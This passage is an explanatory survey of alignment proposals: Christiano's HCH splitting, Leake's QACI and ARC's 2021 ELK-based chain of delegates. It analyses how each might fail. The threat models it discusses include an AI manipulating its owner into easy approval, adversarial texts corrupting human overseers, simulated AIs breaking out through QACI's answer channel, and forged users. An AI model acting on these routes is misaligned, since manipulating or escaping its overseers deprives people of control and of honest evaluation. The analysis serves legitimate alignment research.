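Christiano has a rough mathematical argument for why splitting might work. It starts with a way of picking queries at random. He imagines mixing together all the methods he might use that aren't actively evil, such as typing random characters or thinking of an event in his life and asking about it. Half the time he would use one particular method: pick a random query, imagine answering it, and choose one of the subquestions that come up. If μ(Q) is the probability that this mixture produces the query Q, the complexity of Q in bits is

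k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

A query that comes up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits. Complexity therefore measures the selection pressure needed to find the query by random sampling.

Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k₀ be the complexity of the most complex questions that the group cannot split. Christiano hopes that kₐ is greater than k₀. If so, and if every question above k₀ splits into strictly simpler ones, the group can keep splitting until every piece is too simple to be an attack. The simplest attack on the group will then be more complex than kₐ, and further rounds may raise that complexity again.

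It isn't obvious that a part of a question is simpler than the whole, since a rare question can have rare parts. The special sampling method helps here. If each query has N subquestions, then any subquestion Q′ satisfies

μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum runs over all the queries Qᵢ that could have led to Q′. The 2 is there because Christiano uses this method half the time, and the N because he has to pick one subquestion out of N. If N is 16, the sum is divided by 32, or 2⁵. The subquestion is sure to be simpler than its parent only if no single parent accounts for more than 1/32 of the sum. Each subquestion must therefore drop about five bits of information about where it came from.

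Christiano's example is "When did [a] happen?", which could arise from asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression or was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Suppose there are 1,024 possible parent questions, each with a complexity of 40 bits. Their probabilities add up to 2⁻³⁰, and dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁵, so the subquestion has a complexity of less than 35 bits. With only eight possible parents, the same calculation gives 42 bits, so the subquestion could be more complex than the question it came from. A subquestion that quotes a peculiar sentence from the text against memory erasure has almost no other possible parents. To be safe, the copies have to ask general questions, which lose much of the context.

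Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity wasn't the right one and expected someone to improve on it. He also tried to estimate kₐ for a thoughtful researcher who knows about all the dangers anyone can think of. A person who writes a test query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about 2 million. He suspected that searching for attacks deliberately, even a little, would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If it found them 50 times as often, the ten people could do the equivalent of 100 million random tests in a year.

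He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would not contain an attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Those numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, or about 10 and 38 words of typical English text. He didn't know where between them the attacks would start.

These are one person's guesses, and testing can give them only limited support. If none of 10⁸ random queries is an attack, we can be 95% confident that the attack rate among such queries is below about three in 10⁸. A tree of 10¹² random queries might still contain 30,000 attacks. Queries that an attacker or a search has influenced aren't random, and could include many more.

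### What the group loses

People know many things they can't break into parts, and splitting questions up keeps the copies from using that knowledge. Wei Dai's example is translation. Someone who has read French for years can translate a sentence by looking at it, but can't write down the knowledge they are using. If no copy may see the whole sentence, this ability disappears. Christiano expects that after enough rounds of splitting, the overseer will no longer know any French and will only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He describes this overseer as able to respond only to the billion most common queries.

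Christiano is willing to accept the loss if the group remains universal, meaning that with enough copies it could still become arbitrarily capable. Such a group could learn to use outside information safely, including the work of human translators. An AI in the real world may be able to do this, but a deliberator alone with a computer has no translators to consult. And a person's sense of what they would lose along with their grief may be much more like knowing French than knowing the rules of chess. If so, splitting the question of memory erasure into small pieces removes the judgement that the proposal was supposed to rely on.

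If few enough queries are allowed, a list of prewritten responses can replace the person. A team could write responses to 10⁸ queries in about 500 person-years, at 200,000 responses per person per year. Wei Dai noted that this gives up one of the original attractions of Christiano's approach. A system that learns to reason as people do might cope with problems its designers never foresaw, whereas the writers of a list have to foresee them. Defenders answered that a long list can include many sanity checks, and that a human following a manual would still notice a typing error.

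The group may also behave badly even if every copy behaves well. In Christiano's own example, one copy answers the question "What does the user want?" and another works out what would be best according to that answer. Both steps look harmless, but together they optimize as hard as they can for an approximate description of the user's values. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objects that an agent's alignment applies only to what the agent understands. He uses John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't express their own taste when the room orders from a restaurant. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that aligned parts automatically make an aligned whole. His plan requires the copies to recognize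 and avoid dangerous kinds of optimization. That requires a theory nobody has yet, and he admits that being sensible is not enough.

Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. A reader who looked for recent discussion of the method found one passing reference in three years.

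Wei Dai doubts HCH more generally, with or without splitting, because human reasoning seems very unreliable, even among experts. Most professional decision theorists apparently favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone. Wei Dai counts this as a failure of reasoning, along with almost everyone's overconfidence about ethics, and asks how future historians would explain why HCH was a good target for AI despite such unreliability. The decision theorists would dispute the example. But if they are wrong, a million copies of one of them would probably be wrong too, even without an attack.

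### Tests with people

Researchers can test splitting with people, without any AI. Ought (2020), a research organization, built short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews and asked participants to judge them one step at a time, each with very little context. Without splitting, participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Splitting the arguments into one or two levels of smaller claims improved results across a range of settings. For false claims, the two-level version was more likely to expose at least one step that probably didn't hold. But participants' judgements varied so much that the results depended on how the researchers combined them, and Ought called the performance brittle.

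The results were less encouraging when people had to solve problems together. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists an experiment called Relay Programming, in which participants took turns working on mathematical programming puzzles. One participant remembered spending ten minutes just reading a ten-page document about everything earlier participants had tried, but made good progress when the previous person had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The groups found the puzzles hard, and someone involved in the project could not tell whether to blame the puzzles, the teams or the software. Others have pointed out that splitting questions up might work in very large trees even if no affordable experiment could be large enough to show it.

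Neither experiment included an attacker, so they are evidence about whether splitting can work at all, not about whether it makes a group more secure. Experiments on AI persuasion are more relevant to attacks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Ordinary conversation with a machine can therefore change people's political opinions, but this doesn't show that a text could make a careful person sabotage their own project. Each participant had a short conversation and no copies to check it with, whereas a deliberator could spend years examining a single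 message. However, 77,000 conversations are fewer than a thousandth of the 10⁸ queries that Christiano felt fairly safe about, and a computer with unlimited power could test far more texts on a simulation of one particular reader.

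## Replacing one question in the past: the QACI proposal

HCH assumes a machine that answers any question as its user would. Tamsin Leake tried to define such answers by pointing to a real event. Someone once received a file and wrote another file in reply, and their answer to any new question is what they would have written if the first file had contained that question instead. Leake calls this a question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. Orthogonal, the European non-profit where Leake worked on the idea, announced it as the organization's main project. Orthogonal's plan is to write down a formal goal that would lead to good worlds, and separately to design an AI that pursues whatever formal goal people give it. QACI was its best candidate for the goal.

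### One stored question, one stored answer

The user has a computer generate a gigabyte of random data, for example from webcam noise, and save it as a file called the question. They open the file and save an answer within a week. Random data have no particular answer, so the real week is uneventful. But the user knows the plan, and if the file ever contains readable text, they will work on the problem it describes. The developers start the AI only after the answer has been saved.

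The AI then looks for the action with the highest score. A function scores every available action between 0 and 1. It is the function the user would have written if the file had contained the request "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to a gigabyte. The random data serve to identify the file, because a gigabyte is 8 billion bits and nobody else is likely to have the same file by chance. They contain no information about the user's values.

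Leake points out that an AI that could question a living user would have a reason to manipulate them into answers that made its job easier. Here the interval is over before the AI starts, and the developers choose the inserted text. The design in the early post *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* was more open to manipulation because the user had to read and rate each action under consideration. An action is a string of bits, so an AI looking for the top rating would in effect search for the text that most impressed the user. In the later version, the user writes the scoring function without seeing any particular action, but they could still write one that shows every action to another copy of themselves.

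### Locating the file and replacing it

Leake and Persson's formal version, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, starts with a distribution over worlds. Each world is a computation that runs from a starting state through a series of world-states. Simpler starting states and earlier moments get more weight.

Next, the definition has to find the question inside a world-state. Suppose a whole world-state were the eight bits 10110010 and the stored question were 1011. A program f splits the state into the question and everything else:

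f(10110010) = (1011, 0010).

A second program g puts the parts back together. To insert the question 0001, we compute

g(0001, 0010) = 00010010.

The pair counts only if f can find every possible replacement after g has inserted it. A program that always printed 1011 would fail this test. A less obvious way to cheat is to read some unrelated gigabyte and apply a stored list of corrections that turns it into the question, but the list would be about as long as the question itself, and complicated programs get very little weight.

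For a question b in world-state ω, with everything else written as τ, the weight of a location is

K(f, g) × δ(ω) × the average over b′ of S(ω, g(b′, τ)) / R.

K is larger for simpler pairs of programs, and δ(ω) is the weight of the world-state. S measures how much of the past is shared by the original and altered world-states, R is the time the programs take to run, and b′ runs over all possible replacements. The shared past matters because if a replacement changed the user's childhood as well as the file, the answer would come from a different person.

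The world then runs forward from the altered state until an answer appears. The definition in Leake and Persson includes a cryptographic signature because a bare "yes" would turn up almost anywhere in the world. The signature is a long code, computed from the question and the answer, that the user adds to make the file easy to recognize. It takes up 2³¹ bits, or about 268 megabytes, and leaves about 732 megabytes for the answer.

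Nobody knows which world and which locations are the right ones, so the simplest version of the AI's goal averages over them:

Score(a) = Σ P(h) × uₕ(a).

Here h is a hypothesis about the starting state and the locations, P(h) is its weight, and uₕ(a) is the score that the user located by h would give action a.

### A chain of three intervals

Suppose the user finds q₀, "return a good scoring of actions", in the file. A week is far too short to work one out, but they list some hard cases, including whether people should be free to erase their memories of grief. They return the formula QACI(n₁) instead of a scoring function. Here n₁ is a note containing the list and their first thoughts.

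In the second interval, the file contains n₁. The user spends the week on memory erasure, decides that it depends on what the person has promised to others, and returns QACI(n₂) with a longer note. In the third interval they read n₂, settle the remaining cases and write a scoring function u. The chain is

q₀ → QACI(n₁), n₁ → QACI(n₂), n₂ → u,

and the AI's goal is u. All three intervals begin on the same morning, with the same person in the same state of mind. The user in the third interval doesn't remember the other two and knows only what the note tells them. A thousand years of reflection would take about 52,000 intervals.

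If each interval has a 1% chance of failing, for example because a truck hits the user or spilled coffee ruins the answer, a chain of 52,000 intervals has practically no chance of finishing. Leake proposes running many intervals in parallel at each step and letting later ones ignore missing or garbled answers. If ten run at every step and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail at any step in the chain is about 5 in 10¹⁶.

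Letting answers refer to further intervals also creates a logical difficulty. One critic imagined a user who always returns "one minus whatever this interval returns", which only the value one half can satisfy. More generally, a formal language cannot contain a complete definition of truth for its own formulas. The critic suggested building the definition in levels, so that an interval can call only those on lower levels. The chain above would need three levels. The levels also rule out circular answers like the virus V, but someone has to decide how many to allow.

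### What the user reads

Three kinds of text can reach the user: the question the developers inserted, notes from earlier intervals, and the results of computations earlier users requested.

The developers' question is short and harmless in itself, but a user who finds any readable text in the file can infer that they are probably hypothetical. Leake expects some people to understand such situations well enough to keep working sensibly. One critic wouldn't trust even their own extrapolated values, because a person with control over the universe may want different things than they would in an ordinary life.

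The user starts afresh in each interval, so boredom, loneliness and slow changes of character can't build up over a thousand years as they could in Christiano's 2012 proposal. Anything that changes the user's conclusions has to pass through a file. But the notes are also a danger, because the user in interval 30,000 can't remember what they believed before note 12,000 persuaded them of something, and the note may not mention it. As with the copies in HCH, running ten intervals side by side doesn't protect against a persuasive mistake. Leake conceded that strange ideas might take over such a network of users, and answered only that this seemed unlikely.

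The most dangerous text comes from the third source. A user can return QACI(r), where r is the result of any computation, however long, and the next user will find r in the file. In *All of Tamsin Leake's Comments + Replies*, Adele Lopez asked what would stop a very large computation from becoming an optimizer that tries to hack its way out into the real QACI. Leake answered "nothing fundamentally" and said the user has to be careful about what they run. Lopez replied that this seemed like a big part of solving alignment, since the AI would apply an enormous amount of optimization to evaluating the user's formula.

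Leake suggested that the users could limit the danger by never running expensive computations. Alternatively, they could wait until they had proofs that any they ran were safe, or until they had very slowly and carefully built a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it.

If the users abstained completely, they would have only week-long stretches of human thought and a billion characters of notes to work with. Every user would also have to keep the rule. If each user in a chain of 52,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. A text that persuaded users to make an exception could greatly raise that chance.

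Waiting for proofs is more promising when users can state exactly what a program should do and prove that it does it, as they can for sorting a list. They can't yet state what it means for an essay on memory erasure not to manipulate them, so they have no precise claim to prove. Like Christiano's deliberator, they could start with programs they can check, but they would then have to do much of the early thinking alone.

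Waiting for a corrigible AI means solving much of the alignment problem inside the intervals, as Lopez observed. Leake favors QACI because its users would have as long as they need, whereas people in the real world may soon die because of AI. In another comment, Leake argued that this reduces the design of the goal to the smaller, psychological problem of finding someone smart and reasonable who is likely to keep their values intact. This is a real gain if the main obstacle is time, but much less of one if the obstacle is that a person can't tell which computations will corrupt them, because the chosen person must decide early which ones to run, and every later user inherits the result.

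### A week with the rest of the world in it

Even users who never order a computation rely on one, because each interval is itself a computation of a whole world for a week. Some people in that world may be building AI, as in the simulated Earth of Christiano's proposal. Leake lists the possibility that someone might launch an unaligned superintelligence during an interval as an open problem. A commenter described such an AI realizing that it was in a simulation, breaking into the answer channel and returning "make as many paperclips as possible".

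Caution doesn't protect the user, because the AI doesn't have to persuade them of anything. Leake first suggested that a thousand intervals could check one another, then admitted that the AI could hack the people doing the checking. Shorter intervals would give the AI less time to appear. But if the user had a day instead of a week, they would need seven times as many intervals for the same amount of work, and would spend a larger share of each one reading notes.

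If developers ran the interval years before anyone could build a dangerous AI, they would face little risk of this kind, but they would have to define values using only what people knew at the time.

### Faked copies of the stored data

A manipulator can also supply a false user without influencing the real one. If another world contains the same question file, and an agent there controls what happens after someone replaces the file, the definition may select that agent's answer instead of the user's.

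Leake distinguishes naive mislocations from adversarial ones. In a naive mislocation, the programs f and g pick up something irrelevant, such as a pattern that matches the file by accident. The resulting scores should be mostly noise, which Leake hopes the real user's scores will outweigh. Adversarial mislocations come from agents who want to be found, such as alien superintelligences or AIs built on Earth, and the resulting errors all push in directions those agents have chosen. These agents play the same role as those inside a malign hypothesis.

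The signature protects against them less than its name suggests. An ordinary digital signature depends on a secret key, but Leake and Persson compute theirs from the question and the answer alone, so anyone with enough computing power can sign a false answer. The calculation is meant to be too demanding for the AI or the programs f and g, but feasible for people outside the AI. One idea is to require a quantum computer and restrict the AI to ordinary ones. This would prevent f from generating a false signed answer, but a superintelligence in some other world could build its own quantum computer.

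The definition favours early answers to guard against agents who appear later in the user's own world. For each way of reading the data, it keeps only the matching world-states with the most weight, which are meant to be the closest in time. Suppose the user answers after one week and a hostile AI writes false answers everywhere after 1,000 weeks, about 19 years. If the user's answer and the false ones can be read in the same way, only the user's counts.

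However, the AI could write its answers in a form that a simpler program can read, and the definition looks for the earliest match separately for each program. In Leake and Persson's suggested formulas, weight falls with the square of the delay, so the later answer gets about a millionth of the weight. Each bit saved in the reading programs multiplies the weight by four. Other things being equal, programs 10 bits shorter would offset the 19 years.

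An additional test uses the order of events. *qaci the problem of blob location causality* describes weighting guesses about where a file is, such as 40% for one place and 25% for another, and ruling out or downgrading pairs of guesses that put events in the wrong order. Leake and Persson place the question between two very large files, which might contain a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's code and a language model. The developers make one file before the question and the other after it, but before the AI starts. An agent who copied only the question would fail this test, but one who simulated the whole of Earth could reproduce all three files in the right order.

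The length of the random file may not help much either. If the noise is quantum, on the many-worlds view every possible gigabyte occurs in some branch of the user's world, and the branch with this particular file has a share of about 2 to the power of −8 billion. A forger elsewhere can also generate a random gigabyte and build a false user around whatever comes out. In one branch it will be the right file, and that branch has the same tiny share of the forger's world, so the file's length reduces both shares equally. The large observation files are harder to forge, since random noise almost never looks like Wikipedia, but a forger could use the noise to run simulated histories of Earth instead. Leake lists as an open question whether many-worlds would let alien superintelligences forge any file the developers could produce.

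### When some of the users are false

If forgers get some of the weight, the result depends on how the AI combines the scores. Suppose real users hold 95% of the weight and forgers hold 5%. The real users give action A a score of 0.9 and action B a score of 0.8, while the forgers give A 0 and B 1. The weighted average is 0.855 for A and 0.81 for B, so A wins. But if the real users had given B 0.88, B would have won with 0.886. Because no score can exceed 1, a small minority can't override a strong preference, but it can decide between actions that the real users consider nearly equal. An AI with a vast number of possible actions will probably find many such pairs.

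One critic proposed drawing a single hypothesis at random and following it completely. In this example, that would give a 95% chance that forgers have no influence and a 5% chance that they decide everything. Leake preferred to keep all the hypotheses and take their uncertainty into account. Leake and Persson also suggest, only as a possibility, replacing the average with Rose bargaining, which is supposed to make it harder for one party to gain by threatening the others. Bargaining would still give forgers some influence, and the method has no way to identify them.

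Leake also hoped that the users would find a decision theory under which adversarial locations were no longer a concern. They might, but only the real users would have a reason to apply it on humanity's behalf, and under a hypothesis that locates a false user, the real one never reads the question.

### What replaced the stored file

Leake later worked on a second version, QACI2, which would drop the random file and locate the user as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI. This removes the need to search for a copied file, but a forger could still simulate the computer and its user. In later comments, Leake still names QACI and the epistemic state prior as the two notable attempts to define a good goal mathematically, and says that the epistemic state prior superseded QACI2.

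The post *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* treats malign priors as a central difficulty in designing a goal. If hostile programs dominate the distribution over possible users, adding more constraints on the user's behaviour may not remove them. The post therefore proposes a prior over what the user believes, rather than over programs that might produce the user. The user would type claims in a formal language, some about mathematics and some about how they would behave, and the AI would infer what else they believe. It would use these beliefs to predict what the user's past self would say after long reflection, so the proposal keeps QACI's long reflection.

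The proposal is still a sketch, and its author calls much of the mathematics "pseudomath". One commenter asked how badly it would fail if the user were a poor judge of some important subject, or made claims that had little to do with the facts the AI needed. The author also noted that the old problem could return through the rules of inference the AI needs to fill the gaps between the user's claims. One option is to weight all consistent sets of rules by their simplicity, which may amount to weighting programs by their length again.

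## Doing without the unlimited computer: protected humans in ARC's 2021 definition

In an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) sketched a definition that does not use an unlimited computer. It relies on the judgement of living humans and the people they could become, who eat, sleep and think at an ordinary pace while an AI protects them. They did not intend the sketch to be fully precise or necessarily desirable. They wanted to show that people might be able to give a powerful AI a good goal if it answered fairly simple questions honestly.

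### Why Christiano moved away from the 2012 version

Wei Dai asked what problems with the 2012 definition the new one was trying to solve. Christiano's main concern, which Wei Dai had raised at the time, was that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller concern was that the 2012 definition relies on hypothetical humans who are very unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

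The new definition requires only easy predictions about people and predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make anyway. Christiano would like the people in the definition to be indistinguishable from real ones, so that nobody concludes from their surroundings that they must be one of the humans responsible for working out the AI's goal. The deliberator in the 2012 version would conclude this as soon as they found the unlimited computer.

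### Honest answers to simple questions

The definition assumes a solution to the problem the report is named for, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and takes the series whose predicted video looks best to a human. That series might let a thief take the diamond but make the camera keep showing it. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering. ELK is the problem of training it to report what it knows. ARC considers this problem central to alignment and describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

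Training an AI on questions that humans can answer doesn't ensure that it reports what it knows, because two kinds of system would do equally well. One translates what the AI knows into human terms, and the other works out what a human would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the human. Christiano and colleagues had found no training method that avoided the second kind in every case they could think of.

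The definition needs only a narrow form of ELK, limited to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. In one of the report's examples, Bob says Paris is the capital of France. If a tiny machine in his brain worked out the answer and moved his neurons, the AI must not claim that he answered from what he learned in school. But if Bob picks 7 as a random number because a machine nudged him, "randomness" is an acceptable explanation. Narrow ELK should therefore reveal when something else is answering in a person's place, but it can miss a nudge that changes the person's values years later.

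### A chain of delegates

The question of how good an action's consequences are is far too hard for narrow ELK. The definition replaces it with a question about the next 24 hours: which of these people would you most like to hand your decisions to?

You are H₀. The AI is considering many possible futures, most of which contain people you might trust, such as versions of you from tomorrow. In one future, the AI locks the door tonight and you get a proper meal. In another, it leaves the door open and you miss the meal. You question the AI about tomorrow's you in each future and pick the one who got the meal, who becomes H₁. H₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts whom H₁ would choose as H₂ from the same range of futures, and the process repeats. After many steps, the AI predicts how much the last delegate would like the result of each action it could take now, and acts accordingly.

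This is the simplest version, and it assumes a world without chance. In a realistic version, each person would choose a probability distribution over delegates and would also help judge the futures, instead of leaving all the judging to the last person in the chain.

The table follows one chain through the question of whether people should be free to erase their memories of grief. The dates and choices are invented.

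| Delegate | Whom they choose | Computed results that could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| You today | Tomorrow's you, fed and rested | The AI's answers about possible delegates |
| You after a month | A self who spends time with bereaved friends | Adverts and messages that other people's AIs have optimized |
| You after five years | A self who has asked their own AI for the best case against erasure | A text selected for its effect on them |
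| You after 20 years | A digital process that predicts what hypothetical humans would conclude | Anything that process computes |
| The last delegate | Nobody; they judge the futures | Whatever earlier delegates have passed on |

In the basic arrangement, the delegates decide what to ask and ELK is supposed to keep the answers honest, so the AI has little opportunity to compose the message that would sway them most. But Christiano and colleagues think it would be much better to give the delegates machine assistance. For example, two powerful AIs could debate which person to trust and justify their predictions by questioning the first AI. The debaters would choose which facts to bring up, and their selection of true statements could mislead a delegate as early as the first day.

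The option in the fourth row can bring back everything the definition was supposed to avoid. Christiano allows people to delegate to a process that makes predictions about hypothetical humans. By then, they may have had 20 years to learn about malign hypotheses and siren worlds, more preparation than the deliberator of 2012 had. But choosing the process late doesn't make its internal workings any safer, and a text from year five may have influenced the choice.

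Picking your favourite from a million possible versions of yourself tomorrow is also a search, and it partly selects for versions that seem trustworthy. Christiano and colleagues mention that you might prefer a spread of delegates when the person you pick is unusually likely to choose badly. This is close to Armstrong's advice to choose at random among acceptable worlds.

### Small errors over many days

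If each daily choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong in a way that no later delegate corrects, a ten-year chain of about 3,650 choices has a 31% chance of at least one such error. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk as essentially inevitable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they have to trust that future self to choose well. The comparison is fair for ordinary mistakes, but people have not yet faced opponents who can calculate which small change today will matter in ten years.

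The AI only needs to predict that the last delegate will be unhappy if they have lost the power to decide. It should therefore keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait, even if it can't predict whether the delegate will favour memory erasure. A false conclusion about erasure late in the chain might then make little difference to what the AI does this year. In the 2012 proposal, by contrast, the deliberator's conclusion is the AI's target from the start.

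### Separating the judges from the people they judge

An AI scored by the people around it could raise its score by making them easier to please. For example, it might be able to spend a year either building up resources for its owner (future A) or persuading the owner that they already have enough (future B). If the owner would rate A at 0.7 and B at 0.95, the AI would choose B.

Christiano and colleagues instead have a person from one possible future evaluate a different one. This person asks the present AI what it predicts will happen in A and B, learns that the AI acquires almost nothing in B, and rates A 0.7 and B 0.2. Making the owner in B more contented wouldn't change that 0.2, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating the people in a future that somebody else judges. This doesn't protect a judge whom an advert or an adviser has already misled, and a judge from another future may not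 share the preferences of the people in the one under review.

The separation can also fail when the judge understands too little. Uesato explains this in a follow-up post on the importance of foresight evaluations, which are judgements made before the consequences arrive. If a future contains strange technologies, ideologies and social norms, the judge may fall back on whether its inhabitants seem happy, and manipulation is one way to make them happy. The same problem arises if the AI predicts the inhabitants' written reports instead of what a camera would show, because the judge is then reading the opinions of people the AI could have influenced.

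Christiano's answer is to keep the steps short. He wouldn't expect to be able to tell whether someone in 2030 was doing well. Instead, he would rely on a person in 2028 to judge the person in 2029, and on the person in 2029 to judge the one in 2030. He found this a bit scary, but not really worse than each of us using our own judgement to plan the next year.

### Manipulation that nobody can see

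In the report's example of subtle manipulation, you watch a ten-second advert devised by a brilliant marketer whose only goal is to make paperclips. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote yourself to making them. Nothing in your deliberation looks wrong, and narrow ELK would not reveal a problem.

Christiano and colleagues rely on such effects being rare unless someone selects for them. Before seeing an advert, you had no strong preference about which one you saw. If the marketer considered 1,000 adverts and only one would have convinced you that a world of paperclips is good, 999 of your possible selves think it is bad. If they score that world 0 and the convinced one scores it 1, the average is 0.001. The AI can use this average without knowing how the advert worked. But the protection depends on how hard you are to persuade. If 400 of the adverts would have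 worked, the average would be 0.4.

Wei Dai wondered what would happen if hostile AIs in most possible worlds merged their goals, so that nearly all the adverts promoted the same thing. Christiano first answered a slightly different question, noting that with two manipulators, varying the choices of only one might show no change because the other would succeed whenever the first failed. He hoped to vary all their choices at once but didn't know whether this was realistic. He then explained that the comparison covers the adverts a manipulator considered and rejected, not the goals it might have had, so a merger of goals wouldn't make the rejected adverts any more persuasive. The AI must still be able to report what would have happened if another agent had chosen differently, and Christiano and colleagues think this may remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK.

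Averaging can also give the wrong answer when there is no manipulator. For example, people might stay sane in ordinary air but slowly go mad in most other gas mixtures that they could breathe without immediate harm. The average would then make madness look like the proper result of reflection. The suggested remedy is to give more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. Favouring the default conditions would not be safe, because a manipulator may have arranged them.

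The method also removes good influences. A friend might point out that erasing your grief would also erase a promise you made to the person who died. If few other conversations would have changed your mind, averaging discards the friend's argument, even if it was sound. Wei Dai asked why the method wouldn't filter out good arguments along with bad ones, and Christiano agreed that it would filter out anything that significantly changed your values unless you specifically wanted it. You can decide to listen to the friend, but if you can't say what would make the friend helpful rather than manipulative, the method doesn't provide a way to tell. People could reflect separately until they were wise enough to tell, talk only to those they trust, or commit early to avoiding powerful AI advisers. Each option would also cut them off from some people or ideas that might have corrected them.

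### Improbable people and people who like their own world

Wei Dai also doubted that the AI could predict the later delegates. If every delegate chose someone whose future had a one-in-ten chance given the choices before it, the person 30 steps along would live in a future with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. An AI can gain power by predicting likely futures, so it may never have learned to predict that person. Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist in the world the AI helps bring about. He too was wary of alien humans, partly because they might behave strangely. Keeping the delegates similar makes them easier to predict, but it also rules out delegates who have become so much wiser that they differ greatly from us.

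Even a predictable delegate will be busy with their own life, and Wei Dai asked how anyone would get the delegate's opinion on what the AI should do now. A copy of the delegate in a virtual room could answer, but the copy would know that it wasn't living in the real world, which was also a problem with the 2012 version. Christiano would rather ask each person only what they want their own future to be like, much as they might give instructions to their AI.

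But by then the AI may have failed to gather the resources it needs to carry out those wishes. The calculation then has to favour a different action in the past. Christiano hoped the delegates wouldn't know this was about to happen. They would say what they wanted the AI to do, and the AI would count the future as bad if it couldn't do it. He didn't think this could fully work, because people may become wise enough to see that something in their past went wrong. They may then keep quiet about it, because a different past would mean they never existed.

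For the same reason, they might look for signs that a future is their own and prefer it to the others. The AI would then get a good score whatever it had done earlier, and would lose its reason to gather resources. Christiano saw no way to restore that reason without giving up the separation between the judges and what they judge. He thought many other definitions of values have this problem more severely, and that some avoid it only by being vague about what values are.

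Delegates could also make a mistake in the deliberation itself. Later delegates might regret how they reasoned in the second year, which Christiano considered a problem for any approach. But delegates who never discover the mistake won't regret it, and they will pass on its results to everyone they choose.

### What people give up

In the 2021 definition, most of the thinking has to take place in real time, whereas the deliberator of 2012 could think for a million years before anything happened in our world. Christiano and colleagues assume that people can accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them to work out what is good. They also assume that the AI can keep people reasonably safe and happy while it competes for influence with AIs that don't have to protect anyone. If protecting people seriously handicaps the AI, people may lose control of the future before they have decided what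 to do with it.

The protected humans also lose the vast searches and long proofs that made an unlimited computer attractive, unless they later build something similar. According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, the aim is to let people decide when and how AI takes part in their deliberation, instead of being rushed into it by competition. The definition does not prevent them from consulting a dangerous adviser, even early in the process.
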